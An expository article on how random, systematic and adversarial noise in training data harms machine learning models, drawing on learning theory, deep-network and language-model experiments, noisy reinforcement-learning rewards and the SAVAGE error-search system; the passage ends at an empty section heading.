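# Random, systematic and adversarial noise in machine learning data: how each harms a model and how each is detected

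## What gets corrupted, and the three kinds of noise

Machine learning builds a computer program, called a model, from recorded examples instead of hand-written rules. The records are seldom all correct, because thermometers drift, clerks mistype, annotators disagree about the same photograph, and occasionally somebody alters the data on purpose. Corruption, or noise, is any change that makes a recorded value differ from the true one. *Picket* (Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas, 2020), a paper on a system of the same name for guarding tabular data, divides corruption into random, systematic and adversarial noise. The division matters because a remedy for one kind can be useless against another. For instance, collecting more data helps a lot when a sensor's readings fluctuate randomly, but it doesn't help when the sensor is miscalibrated.

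### Records, labels and queries

A factory that wants to predict which machines will soon break down might record each machine's temperature, vibration and age, and whether it failed within the following month. Temperature, vibration and age are features, the model's inputs. Whether the machine failed is the label, the answer the model should learn to give. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls the features and label of one case together an example. The task is classification if the labels are categories (failed, did not fail) and regression if they are numbers, such as the days until failure.

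Most learning algorithms train a model by empirical risk minimization, which means searching a family of candidate models for the one that disagrees with the recorded labels on the smallest share of the training examples. The algorithm has no other access to the truth, so if a healthy machine is labeled "failed", it counts an error against every candidate that correctly classifies the machine as healthy. With enough such mislabeled examples, the candidate with the fewest counted errors can be a bad model.

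After training, the model receives queries. Each query consists of the features of a machine whose outcome is still unknown, and the model returns a prediction. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the two periods the training stage and the deployment stage, and classifies attacks as poisoning if they happen in training and evasion if they happen in deployment. When the attack is on data, poisoning is adversarial noise in the training set and evasion is adversarial noise in a query. NIST's taxonomy does not cover accidental faults, such as a drifting thermometer.

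Noise can corrupt the training features, the training labels or the features of a query, which has no label. A bad value in a query spoils at most the answer to that query, while a bad value in the training set can affect every answer the model later gives. *Noise Models in Classification* (Sáez, 2022) reviews 72 procedures for deliberately adding errors to clean data, and notes that noise in features gets less attention than noise in labels. It also finds that the procedures are named inconsistently. The simplest one swaps each label for a different one with the same fixed probability. Different papers call it "symmetric", "uniform" or "random", and some use "symmetric" and "uniform" for other procedures.

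### The three definitions

Liu and colleagues describe random noise as "drawn from some unknown distribution that does not depend on the data". Nobody can predict or reproduce an individual error. Sensor jitter is a common example, as when a sensor on a machine at a steady 70 degrees reads 70.3, then 69.8, then 70.1. Many models tolerate purely random noise in training, but a large random error in a query can still produce a false prediction.

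Systematic noise "depends on values in the data and leads to repeated errors". For example, a badly calibrated thermometer might always read five degrees high. Such errors shift the distribution of the data, meaning how often each value occurs. The harm depends on how heavily the prediction relies on the corrupted feature and on whether the fault is the same everywhere. If the same bad thermometer supplies every temperature in both training and use, the model can learn a threshold five degrees higher and lose no accuracy. The fault does harm when it affects only some machines, or when an engineer repairs the thermometer after training.

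Adversarial noise is corruption that someone introduces "to explicitly mislead ML models and harm their performance". For example, a supplier that wants its worn machines to pass inspection might plant training records of hot, shaking machines labelled "did not fail". An attacker who corrupts training data this way aims to make the model learn a bad decision boundary, the line that separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get the other. Once the model is in use, an attacker can instead alter a query so that the model answers it wrongly. The noise usually depends on both the data and the model under attack, although some attacks work across several models.

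Liu and colleagues created each kind of noise for their experiments. They first rescaled every numerical column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of one. They then made random noise by adding draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and systematic noise by adding the same amount to every corrupted cell. In columns of categories, random noise replaced a value with another from the same column, while systematic noise followed a fixed substitution rule based on the original value and the value in one other column, so the same pair always produced the same wrong entry. They made adversarial noise to target a specific model, either by computing poisoned records against it or by altering queries in small steps chosen to make it fail, with no feature moving by more than 0.2.

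The definition is somewhat loose. A fixed amount added to a number fits the "repeated errors" half better than the "depends on values" half, because it does not depend on any value in the row. *QuAIL* (2026), which tests a training method on 50 datasets, makes a similar distinction between corruption "completely at random" and corruption "not at random". In the second kind, the size of the error grows with the feature's value.

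The definitions can be compared by predictability, repeatability and harm. An error is predictable if someone who knows the conditions could predict it, and repeatable if the same conditions produce the same error again. Harm is the error's effect on the model.

| Kind | Predictability | Repeatability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the overall spread, never the single error | None: the same conditions give a different error | Often small in training; a large error can spoil a single prediction |
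| Systematic | High, once someone has found the fault | High: the same conditions give the same error | A biased distribution; the cost depends on which feature it affects |
| Adversarial | Follows the attacker's aim, which the defender may not know | At the attacker's choice; some attacks also work on other models | Intended, and as large as the attacker can make it |

### Where the kinds come from

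The words "random" and "systematic" come from the theory of measurement. In 1780, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli distinguished between errors in pendulum clocks that vary from swing to swing and errors that persist. He found that the varying errors add up in proportion to the square root of the elapsed time, and a persistent error in proportion to the time itself.

The modern definitions keep that contrast. JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner", and notes that its expected value is generally taken to be zero. Systematic error "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and anyone who knows its size can correct for it. Both definitions rely on measuring the same thing repeatedly, which is rarely possible with training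 data. The factory has one temperature per machine per day, and nobody can retake Tuesday's reading to see whether the error returns. Liu and colleagues ask instead whether the error depends on the values in the data.

The measurement definitions of random and systematic error don't cover errors that somebody chose. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from how many examples, supplied one definition that does. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li took the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's model of learning and let an adversary produce the errors. This adversary has unlimited computing power and sees the entire history of the algorithm's computation. Few real attackers are nearly that capable, but Kearns and Li chose the assumption deliberately, because a guarantee that holds against such an adversary also holds against any weaker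 one.

Security researchers came to the same idea from practice. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. A few careful changes could get an email past a simple filter while keeping the message readable. For example, spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of honest mail. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues sorted such attacks into those on training and those on a finished model.

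The two traditions still define the adversary differently. Diochnos reserves "noise" for cases in which chance decides which examples the adversary may change, and "poisoning" for cases in which the adversary picks the examples and has a fixed budget of changes. A planted record is not noise under that definition, but Liu and colleagues use the word more broadly and include planted records.

### What each kind does to an average

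Computing an average is enough to show how the three kinds of noise differ. Suppose the factory has 10,000 readings whose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The noise rate, written η, is 5%, so 500 readings are corrupt.

In the random case, each of the 500 errors is drawn from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 5. Some errors are positive and some negative, so they largely cancel. Their sum is typically about 5 × √500, or 112, compared with 2,500 if every error were 5 in the same direction. A sum of 112 moves the average of the 10,000 readings by about 0.011, which is hardly more than the uncertainty in the average of 10,000 clean readings (1/√10,000, or 0.01).

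If a miscalibrated sensor instead adds exactly 5 to each of the same 500 readings, the errors don't cancel. They sum to 2,500 and move the average by 0.25, more than twenty times as far, although the individual errors are of similar size.

An adversary can do more. Suppose a plausibility check rejects anything more than 20 above the mean, so the adversary sets all 500 corrupted readings to exactly 20 above it. This raises the average by an expected 1.0 if the overwritten readings are chosen at random, or by about 1.1 if the adversary can choose them and takes the 500 lowest. Without the check, the shift could be arbitrarily large, because a single corrupted value can move the mean as far as the adversary likes (*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, 2024). In this example, one reading 10,000 above the mean would do as much damage as all 500 at the limit of 20.

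Let the factory now collect a million readings, with 5% of them still corrupt. The effect of the random noise falls to about 0.0011. The miscalibrated sensor still moves the average by 0.25 and the adversary still moves it by 1. The formulas show why. For n readings, the shifts are:

- random noise with standard deviation σ: about σ√(η/n)
- a fixed error b: ηb
- an adversary with a cap M above the mean: about ηM

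Only the formula for random noise contains n. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) gives a more general result of the same form. Redrawing a randomly chosen share η of the data from the original distribution moves the mean of a single variable by an amount on the order of √(η/n). This amount includes no term proportional to η itself, which is the kind of term that more data cannot remove.

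Using a different statistic can help when collecting more data doesn't. The median is the middle reading after sorting, so it depends on how many readings lie above and below it, not on how far away they are. Five hundred randomly placed false readings at 20 above the mean shift the median by only about 0.07, but they shift the average by 1. Planting them at 20 million instead would shift the median by the same 0.07. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) puts the median's breakdown point, the largest share of the data that can be arbitrarily corrupted while the estimate stays bounded, at approximately one half.

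The median does not reliably protect against systematic error, however. It limits the effect of the large fixed error of 5, which also shifts it by about 0.07. But if the sensor adds only 0.5 to its 500 readings, the median moves by 0.024, almost as much as the average, which moves by 0.025. With errors this small, the bad readings are mixed in with the correct ones, and sorting cannot separate them. If the miscalibrated sensor took all 10,000 readings, the median would be off by the full error.

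### What is in dispute

Three claims about machine learning in general rest on similar arithmetic. One is that random noise is mostly tolerable, because its effects cancel given enough examples. Diochnos reports that learning can succeed even when labels are flipped at random at a rate close to one half.

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) argues that the danger of systematic error is underrated because existing tests often use random or hand-made errors and miss the systematic ones that occur in practice. In its experiments, even small systematic corruptions severely degraded the performance of models that relied on data-cleaning and bias-reduction methods.

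Deliberate corruption calls for worst-case assumptions. The classic result of Kearns and Li, as Diochnos states it, is that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε if an adversary controls both the features and the labels of a share ε/(1+ε) of the examples. For a target of 10% error, that share is about 9%.

The ranking in the example may not hold for a model with thousands or billions of adjustable parameters, which is more complicated than an average. The ranking also depends on the error sizes, which were chosen by hand. A fixed error of 0.1, for instance, would have done 200 times less damage than the adversary. Experiments are needed to measure how much each kind of noise harms a real model at the same noise rate.

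The three kinds are also not clearly distinct. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines* uses an optimization procedure to find the realistic systematic error that hurts a model most, so the error is systematic but chosen as an adversary would choose it. A detector tuned to find odd records may also miss adversarial noise, because a competent attacker plants records that look normal, whereas random and systematic errors tend to make a record inconsistent with itself.

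## The case that random noise mostly averages out

In classification, random label flips make every candidate rule look worse but leave the order of the candidates unchanged. This differs from averaging, where random errors cancel, because a flipped label has no sign. Angluin and Laird (1988) turned this idea into a theorem in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Their running example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by appearance. During training the official searches everyone's luggage, but sometimes misses contraband or catches an innocent traveler in whose bag someone else has hidden it. Each traveler independently gets the wrong label with the same probability η, which is below one half. Learning theorists now call this random classification noise.

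### Why the best rule still looks best

Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in a share e of cases, its true error. Someone who has only the noisy labels cannot observe e, but can count how often the rule disagrees with the labels. With two possible answers, a disagreement arises in two ways:

- The rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability e(1 − η).
- The rule is right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)η.

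If both are wrong, they agree. Adding the two probabilities gives a disagreement rate of η + (1 − 2η)e.

At a noise rate of η = 0.2, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, a rule with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23%, and a rule with a true error of 15% disagrees with 29%. The rules stay in the right order at any noise rate below one half because 1 − 2η is then positive. Diochnos points out that this holds even if none of the candidate rules is perfect. An algorithm that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore has the right objective, even though any label could be wrong. At η = 0.5, every rule disagrees with half the labels, and the labels carry no information.

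The derivation uses the same η for every example. If some examples are harder to label than others, as in the Massart noise model, the simple formula no longer holds.

### The price in examples

The formula gives expected rates, but in a small sample a bad rule can outscore a better one by chance. Noise makes this more likely because it narrows the gap between rules. The gap between true errors of 5% and 15% shrinks from 10 points to 6 at η = 0.2 and to 2 at η = 0.4. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap half as wide takes four times as many examples to detect. Noise therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 2.8 at η = 0.2, 25 at η = 0.4 and 2,500 at η = 0.49.

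Angluin and Laird proved that this price is enough. Let the algorithm choose among N candidate rules, one of which is correct. Let ε be the error it must stay below, δ the acceptable probability of failure, and η_b a known upper limit on the noise rate. In Diochnos's version of the theorem, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements succeeds if the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²).

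The proof compares the correct rule, which disagrees with a share η of the labels, with the bad rules, which disagree with at least η + ε(1 − 2η). If the sample is large enough to estimate every candidate's disagreement rate to within half the gap between these two rates, no bad rule will disagree with fewer of the sample's labels than the correct one. For 1,000 candidates, a target error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,100 examples as η_b approaches zero, 5,900 at η_b = 0.2 and 53,000 at η_b = 0.4. The number of candidates matters much less because it enters the formula through a logarithm, so having a million candidates instead of a thousand would raise these figures by about 65%.

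If every label is certain to be right, an algorithm can discard a rule at its first mistake, and by Angluin and Laird's calculation the same task then needs only about 100 examples. Much of the increase from 100 to 2,100 comes from a loose bound, however. Diochnos notes that Laird later found a tighter one, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The algorithm doesn't need to be given the noise rate, η, in advance. The correct rule disagrees with the labels only where the labels are wrong, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries upper limits on η of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing a larger sample each time, and stops when some candidate's disagreement rate is clearly below the current limit. If η is 0.2, the procedure should reject 1/4, because 0.2 is not far enough below it, and stop at 3/8.

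*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, calls random classification noise "relatively benign" compared with the malicious noise of Kearns and Li.

### Learning from averages

Having enough examples doesn't help if the computation takes too long. Angluin and Laird also gave evidence that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples is computationally intractable in general. Fast algorithms exist for many kinds of rules, but some of these algorithms fail if even one label is wrong.

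The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* uses rules that join conditions with "and" to illustrate the problem. Suppose a machine in the factory fails exactly when it is both hot and shaking. A simple algorithm starts with a long list of possible conditions, such as hot, shaking, old and recently moved, and removes a condition whenever a machine labelled "failed" does not meet it. With clean labels it never removes "hot", because every failed machine is hot. But if a single cool, healthy machine is mislabelled "failed", the algorithm removes "hot" permanently.

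Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, proposed restricting algorithms to a safer kind of evidence. A statistical query algorithm works only from estimates of how often something happens across the whole population, each accurate to within a stated tolerance, and never handles individual examples. In the factory, it might use the share of cool machines that fail.

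Noise distorts such a share in a known way, so the algorithm can undo the distortion. If a share q of a group of machines truly fail, the share labelled "failed" is η + (1 − 2η)q, by the same reasoning as before. Let η be 0.2 again. If 20% of the cool machines are labelled "failed", then q is zero, and heat is necessary for failure. If 35% of the new machines are labelled "failed", then q is (0.35 − 0.2)/0.6, or 25%, so new machines do fail and "old" does not belong in the rule.

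Kearns proved more generally that any class of rules that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently from randomly mislabeled examples, at any noise rate below one half. This included almost every class then known to be efficiently learnable from clean data.

The notable exception was parity rules, which answer "yes" if an odd number of features from some hidden set are switched on. An algorithm can find the hidden set from clean examples by solving a system of exact equations, but a few wrong labels make the equations inconsistent. Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm can learn parity from statistical queries, so averages can't replace the equations in an efficient algorithm. By Angluin and Laird's theorem, noisy examples still contain enough information to identify the rule, but Kearns knew of no efficient way to find it.

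### When noise in a feature helps, and when it does not average out

Small random errors in the features can even improve a model. Suppose a model predicts wear y as a weight w times vibration x, both measured from their averages. The sensor records x + u, where u is random noise with mean zero and variance s². The model's expected squared error on the recorded data is then

E[(y − w(x + u))²] = E[(y − wx)²] + w²s².

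The first term on the right is the error the model would have on clean data. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the weight, so training on noisy features favors small weights. Statisticians often add the same penalty deliberately, in a method called ridge regression. This is a form of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its sample. With 30 machines and 20 features, some feature will probably seem to predict wear by chance, and the penalty limits how much weight it gets.

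With plenty of data the model needs no such protection, but the penalty is still there. The weight that minimizes the expected error is the true slope multiplied by

σ² / (σ² + s²),

where σ² is the variance of the true feature. The ratio is the share of the recorded variance that is real. If the true slope is 1 and the noise has the same variance as the vibration itself, the model learns a slope of 0.5.

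Collecting data from more machines does not correct this error. If wear depends exactly on vibration, a sample of 100 machines gives a slope of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.05, and a sample of a million gives the same wrong slope with a standard error of 0.0005. If the same noise were instead in the recorded wear, which is the label here, the expected slope would still be 1.

Repeated readings of each machine do help, because averaging them reduces the noise itself. Averaging four independent readings per machine cuts the noise variance s² to a quarter and raises the learned slope to 0.8. An engineer who knows s² can also correct the learned slope by dividing it by the ratio.

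Whether the shrunken slope does harm depends on how it is used. If the model makes predictions from the same noisy sensor, 0.5 is the best slope, since half of the variance in its readings is noise. But if the factory buys a better sensor, the old model will predict only half of the wear that high vibration causes. An engineer who uses the slope to decide whether damping the vibration is worth the money will also underestimate the benefit by half.

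### Why unequal noise is so much worse

Angluin and Laird studied noise only in the labels, and warned that errors in the examples themselves could mean measuring a rule's accuracy on the wrong distribution. Goldman and Sloan (1991), in *The Difficulty of Random Attribute Noise*, studied the opposite case, in which labels are correct and yes-or-no features flip at random. They found an algorithm that learns "and" rules when all features flip at the same rate, even an unknown one, as long as it is below one half. But they also proved that when the rates are unknown and differ between features, random flips are "nearly as harmful as malicious noise".

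*List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the unknown noise rates can exceed 2ε, where ε is the target error, no algorithm can guarantee to meet the target, however many examples it has. The proof uses two cases that have different correct answers but produce identical data.

Two factories show how this can happen. In both, half the machines run hot and half shake. Each machine does both or neither, except for a random 10% that do only one. In the first factory, heat causes failure, the thermometer misreads 10% of the machines, and the vibration sensor is perfect. In the second, shaking causes failure, the vibration sensor misreads 10%, and the thermometer is perfect.

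The records of the two factories look exactly alike. In both, the temperature and vibration records each disagree with the failures on 10% of machines, independently of each other. No number of records is enough to determine which factory they came from. The rules "hot machines fail" and "shaking machines fail" give different answers for 10% of machines, so any rule an algorithm returns must be wrong about at least 5% of machines in one of the factories.

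When both sensors have the same noise rate, the tie disappears and the true cause again has the fewest disagreements with the failures. If heat is the cause and each sensor is wrong on 10% of machines, the temperature record disagrees with the failures 10% of the time. By the formula for flipped labels, the vibration record disagrees 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%, of the time.

The difficulty therefore comes from not knowing the noise rates. Cheraghchi and colleagues report that efficient algorithms exist for "and" rules if the individual rates are known, so testing each sensor against a reliable one would solve the problem in the factory. When the rates are unknown, they propose returning a short list of rules, at least one of which is accurate. They proved that this is possible for "and" rules with few conditions if the true features are sufficiently independent. For parity rules and majority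 votes over many features, any list guaranteed to include an accurate rule is exponentially long.

The impossibility result applies to finding the true rule. Cheraghchi and colleagues call predicting from the noisy readings a much easier task. A model that will always receive readings from the same two sensors doesn't need to know which factory it is in, because the best prediction from the recorded values is the same in both. This may explain why practical tests have sometimes found feature noise less harmful than label noise. Angluin and Laird cite experiments by Quinlan in 1986, which varied the two separately and generally found wrong labels more damaging.

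### Deep networks and random labels

A deep neural network can memorize wrong labels, and it has so many possible settings that the theorem for N candidates gives no useful guarantee. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether random noise still averages out. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) ran an early test on image classification in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, adding more and more randomly labeled images to a fixed set of correctly labeled ones.

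On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. At that level, only 11 labels in every 101 are correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels were random. A single-layer network reached only about 40% at the same noise level. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On the much harder ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

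The results look more dramatic than they are because this design never reduced the number of clean images, and Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean images when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The full training set had to grow from about 22,000 to 510,000 images, or 23-fold. Over the same range, the correct label's lead over chance shrank from 1/11 to 1/51, a factor of about 4.6, whose square is 21.5. The square law for simple rules therefore comes close to predicting how much more data a deep network needs.

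Neural networks can tolerate random labels because they learn in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Within a batch, random labels push the network in different directions and largely cancel out, leaving a weaker push from the correct labels. Larger batches partly make up for that weakness. Networks also tolerated noise that favored particular wrong classes, as long as the correct label was still at least slightly more common than any other.

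### Random text in language-model training

A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Web text contains some gibberish, for example from decoding errors. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such noise by training GPT-2-sized models (124 million parameters) on 8 billion tokens of web text plus random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% random tokens and by about 1% with 20%.

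Ru and colleagues attribute the small effect to how rarely gibberish resembles the beginning of a real sentence, so learning to continue gibberish does little to change how a model continues real text. Their models trained on noisy data even predicted text from arXiv and Wikipedia slightly better than the clean model did. This is consistent with regularization, but the experiment did not test for it.

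They also used the models for four text-classification tasks. With a simple classifier on top, average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3% for the one with 20% noise. It fell to 69.8% with a different kind of noise, made of tokens from a narrow band of the vocabulary, even though this noise had raised the loss less than the other had. A more flexible classifier removed the difference.

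*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) also found more tolerance of noise than simple theories of sample size suggest. As token quality fell, the effective size of the data set shrank less than proportionally. The paper suggests this is because language is redundant, so a partly corrupted passage still carries useful context.

A larger study reached a different conclusion about the risk. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 runs per setting that differed only in their random seed. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed well above its previous best for at least 600 steps. No run on clean data diverged, but some runs on noisy data did, more often in larger models. Depth affected divergence more than width did. With only 5% noise, a 35-layer model with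 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs.

The type of noise explains part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that noise tokens drawn from a small set are far more disruptive than tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, and Ru and colleagues used noise close to the second kind. Most of the scaling tests by Zhang and colleagues scattered five different noise tokens inside real documents. Real noise can also draw on a small set of tokens, since the long codes that identify files consist only of digits and a few letters. However, the models Zhang and colleagues tested lacked query-key normalization, a common stabilizing technique, so the divergence rates may not apply to models that have it.

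The averaging argument is about which model has the fewest errors given enough data. It assumes that training finds that model, so it doesn't cover cases where training diverges.

### Random errors in rewards

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checking program marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. A checker's mistake acts like a flipped label. If the correct reward r is 0 or 1 and the checker flips it with probability p, the expected reward is p + (1 − 2p)r, which has the same form as the formula for labels.

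Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on 374 short programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. Their main experiment flipped the results for all answers to a problem at once, and redrew the flips each time the problem came up. With a perfect checker, the average score late in training was 0.890. The score stayed within 1 point of that at noise rates up to 20%, fell by 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at noise rates of 40% and above. Each setting had only three to six runs, so the data are also compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points at 20% noise.

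Flipping individual answers did more damage than flipping whole groups, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of only 10%. The expected reward is the same in both cases, but training compares each reward with the others in its group and divides by their spread. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, flipping the whole group leaves eight equal rewards and therefore no training signal. Flipping one answer makes it look like the only failure, so training strongly penalizes a correct answer.

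Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of reward errors and concluded that random ones mostly slow learning down. When a checker accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones, the useful signal is multiplied by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If both rates are η, J is 1 − 2η again. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts slower learning when J is positive, none when J is zero, and collapse when J is negative. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on decimal sums and found that moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final score.

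Other results fit less well. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped in training, against 76% without noise. In the same experiment, a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was 0.4 and the noise should only have slowed its learning. In the experiments of *Rate or Fate?*, two checkers with the same J of 0.3 also led to different scores. The score was 16.0 when most errors were correct programs rejected and 14.6 when most were wrong ones accepted, against 20.8 with a clean checker. Training has a limited budget, so a model that learns too slowly ends up worse.

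Zhu and Kang (2026) raise the strongest objection in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier work had reported that models learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were right. After they removed these, the loss in performance grew steadily from 1.5% with a tenth of the answers wrong to 9.8% with all of them wrong. Using random numbers as answers made the model worse than it was before training.

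The results for entirely wrong keys do not contradict the averaging argument. When every key is wrong, correct answers almost never earn a reward while some wrong ones do, so J is at or below zero and there is no useful signal to recover. The losses at lower error rates are more relevant, but most of those wrong keys were answers a model had produced, not random errors in Angluin and Laird's sense, so training often rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Even so, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which used each model's most frequent wrong answer as the false key, found results close to clean training in most settings with up to 30% of keys wrong.

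Zhu and Kang also object that random flips poorly imitate the errors of real checkers, which usually follow fixed rules. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors each time a problem came up in training, so a problem with a false reward in one pass would probably get a true one in the next. An error in an answer key is the same on every pass, so only more questions can average it out, not more passes over the same ones.

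## The case that systematic errors are the underrated danger

Many errors in ordinary data follow a repeated pattern. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Jiongli Zhu, Geyang Xu and colleagues argue that errors in real tables are rarely independent. For example, patients flagged as "low-risk" in medical records may not be sent for lab tests, so their results are missing, and loan data often lack repayment histories for the people most likely to default. Tests that use random errors can miss such patterns. None of the seven earlier testing efforts that Zhu, Xu and colleagues compared with their own searched for the most harmful realistic error.

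### Gaps in census tables

Zhu, Xu and colleagues examined how much structure real errors have in 398 public census tables, in which more than 1,100 columns had gaps. For each of these columns, they used the other fields in a row to predict whether its entry was missing. If gaps occurred purely by chance, the other fields would contain no information about them. The predictions were scored by F1, which averages the share of predicted gaps that are real and the share of real gaps that are predicted. F1 was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, in 91% of the columns.

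Statisticians classify gaps in data by what the gaps depend on. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) traces this scheme to Donald Rubin's work of 1976. In the factory, temperatures are "missing completely at random" if the thermometers drop out regardless of anything in the data. They are "missing at random", a standard but misleading phrase, if dropout depends only on recorded values, as when older machines have worse thermometers. They are "missing not at random" if dropout depends on the lost value itself, as when thermometers fail in the heat. An engineer can estimate the lost temperatures of old machines from other old machines whose thermometers worked, but if every hot machine loses its reading, the data contain no high temperatures to base an estimate on.

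The census survey is good evidence that most gaps are not completely random. It can't show whether the gaps depend on the missing values, because nobody has those values, and *How to rank imputation methods?* notes that the mechanism behind real gaps is generally unknown. A predictable gap need not be an error, since a census might leave "occupation" blank for every small child. A high F1 is also easy to reach in a nearly empty column. If 95% of the entries are missing, always guessing "missing" gives an F1 of 0.97.

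### How a few wrong labels can reverse a decision

The structure of label errors matters because a model makes different decisions for different kinds of cases, and wrong labels can be rare overall but outnumber right ones in one kind. Suppose the factory has 10,000 machines, 800 of them from one supplier, and the features fully determine which machines fail. If a technician misreads that supplier's error codes and mislabels 60% of its machines, 480 labels are wrong, or 4.8% of the data.

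The true rule fails to match 480 training labels, all of them wrong. A rule that reverses the answer for this supplier's machines and is right about all others fails to match only 320, the supplier's correct labels. Empirical risk minimization therefore selects the reversed rule, which is wrong about all 800 of the supplier's machines. The model's true error is 8%, higher than the noise rate in its training data.

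If the technician instead scatters 480 wrong labels evenly, about 38 of them fall on this supplier's machines. A rule that reversed the answers for the supplier would match those 38 labels but contradict about 762 others, raising the total number of disagreements to roughly 1,200. The true rule disagrees with only 480 labels, so it still fits the data much better, and no decision changes.

With ten times as many machines, the clustered errors would give 4,800 disagreements for the true rule and 3,200 for the reversed one, so the wrong choice would become more certain. The reversed rule fits the labels better once more than half of the group's labels are wrong. If the group makes up a share g of the data and all the errors fall within it, that happens at an overall noise rate just above g/2, which is 4% here and would be 0.5% for a group of 1%.

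The example depends on two conditions. First, the technician must mislabel more than half of the supplier's machines. At 40%, the true rule would still disagree with the fewest labels, though by a smaller margin. Second, the model must be able to tell the supplier's machines from the others. If the features don't identify them, the model makes the same predictions for them as for similar machines from other suppliers, whose correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

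### How SAVAGE describes an error

Zhu, Xu and colleagues built SAVAGE, a system that searches for the structured errors that do the most damage. It describes each error using a dependency graph, which shows what values influence the error, and a corruption pattern, which specifies the rows it affects and how it changes them.

The loan example has a column for whether each applicant repaid. The graph includes both the actual outcome and the recorded one. Arrows lead to the recorded outcome from the actual outcome, the applicant's demographic group, and a random number between 0 and 1. Other columns, such as credit history and employment, have no arrow to the recorded outcome because they don't affect whether the outcome gets recorded.

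The pattern then selects applicants from a particular group with a particular outcome. For each one, SAVAGE draws the random number and deletes the recorded outcome if the number is at most p. With p = 0.95, this deletes the outcomes of 95% of the selected applicants and nobody else's.

Suppose the group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 repaid and 400 defaulted, and the pattern deletes the outcomes of 380 defaulters. That leaves 20 recorded defaults and 600 repayments. If the lender drops the incomplete rows, the group's default rate appears to be 3.2% instead of 40%. Filling the gaps with the most common recorded outcome, a standard repair, lowers it to 2%. If the pattern instead deleted repayments at the same 95% rate, 400 defaults and 30 repayments would remain, and the default rate would appear to be 93%. Deleting 380 outcomes at random would leave the rate at about 40%.

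The same framework covers wrong labels and selection bias, in which whole rows are missing. In one example, a computer error in a gynecological ward removes some female patients from a medical dataset.

To find harmful patterns, SAVAGE corrupts the training data, runs the full cleaning and training process, and measures the resulting model on clean test data. It starts with patterns that depend on a single column, such as occupation, and tunes each pattern's range of values and probability p to lower the model's score as far as possible. It keeps the most harmful patterns, adds another column to them, such as age, and stops when a further column no longer makes the model worse. A budget caps the share of rows it may corrupt.

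The harm from systematic errors does not shrink as the dataset grows. Zhu, Xu and colleagues searched a 1% sample of 3.2 million loan applications for error patterns, then applied those patterns to the full set. The models scored about the same as they had on the sample, and some patterns lowered AUC by more than 0.15.

### Effects on cleaning, fairness and prediction intervals

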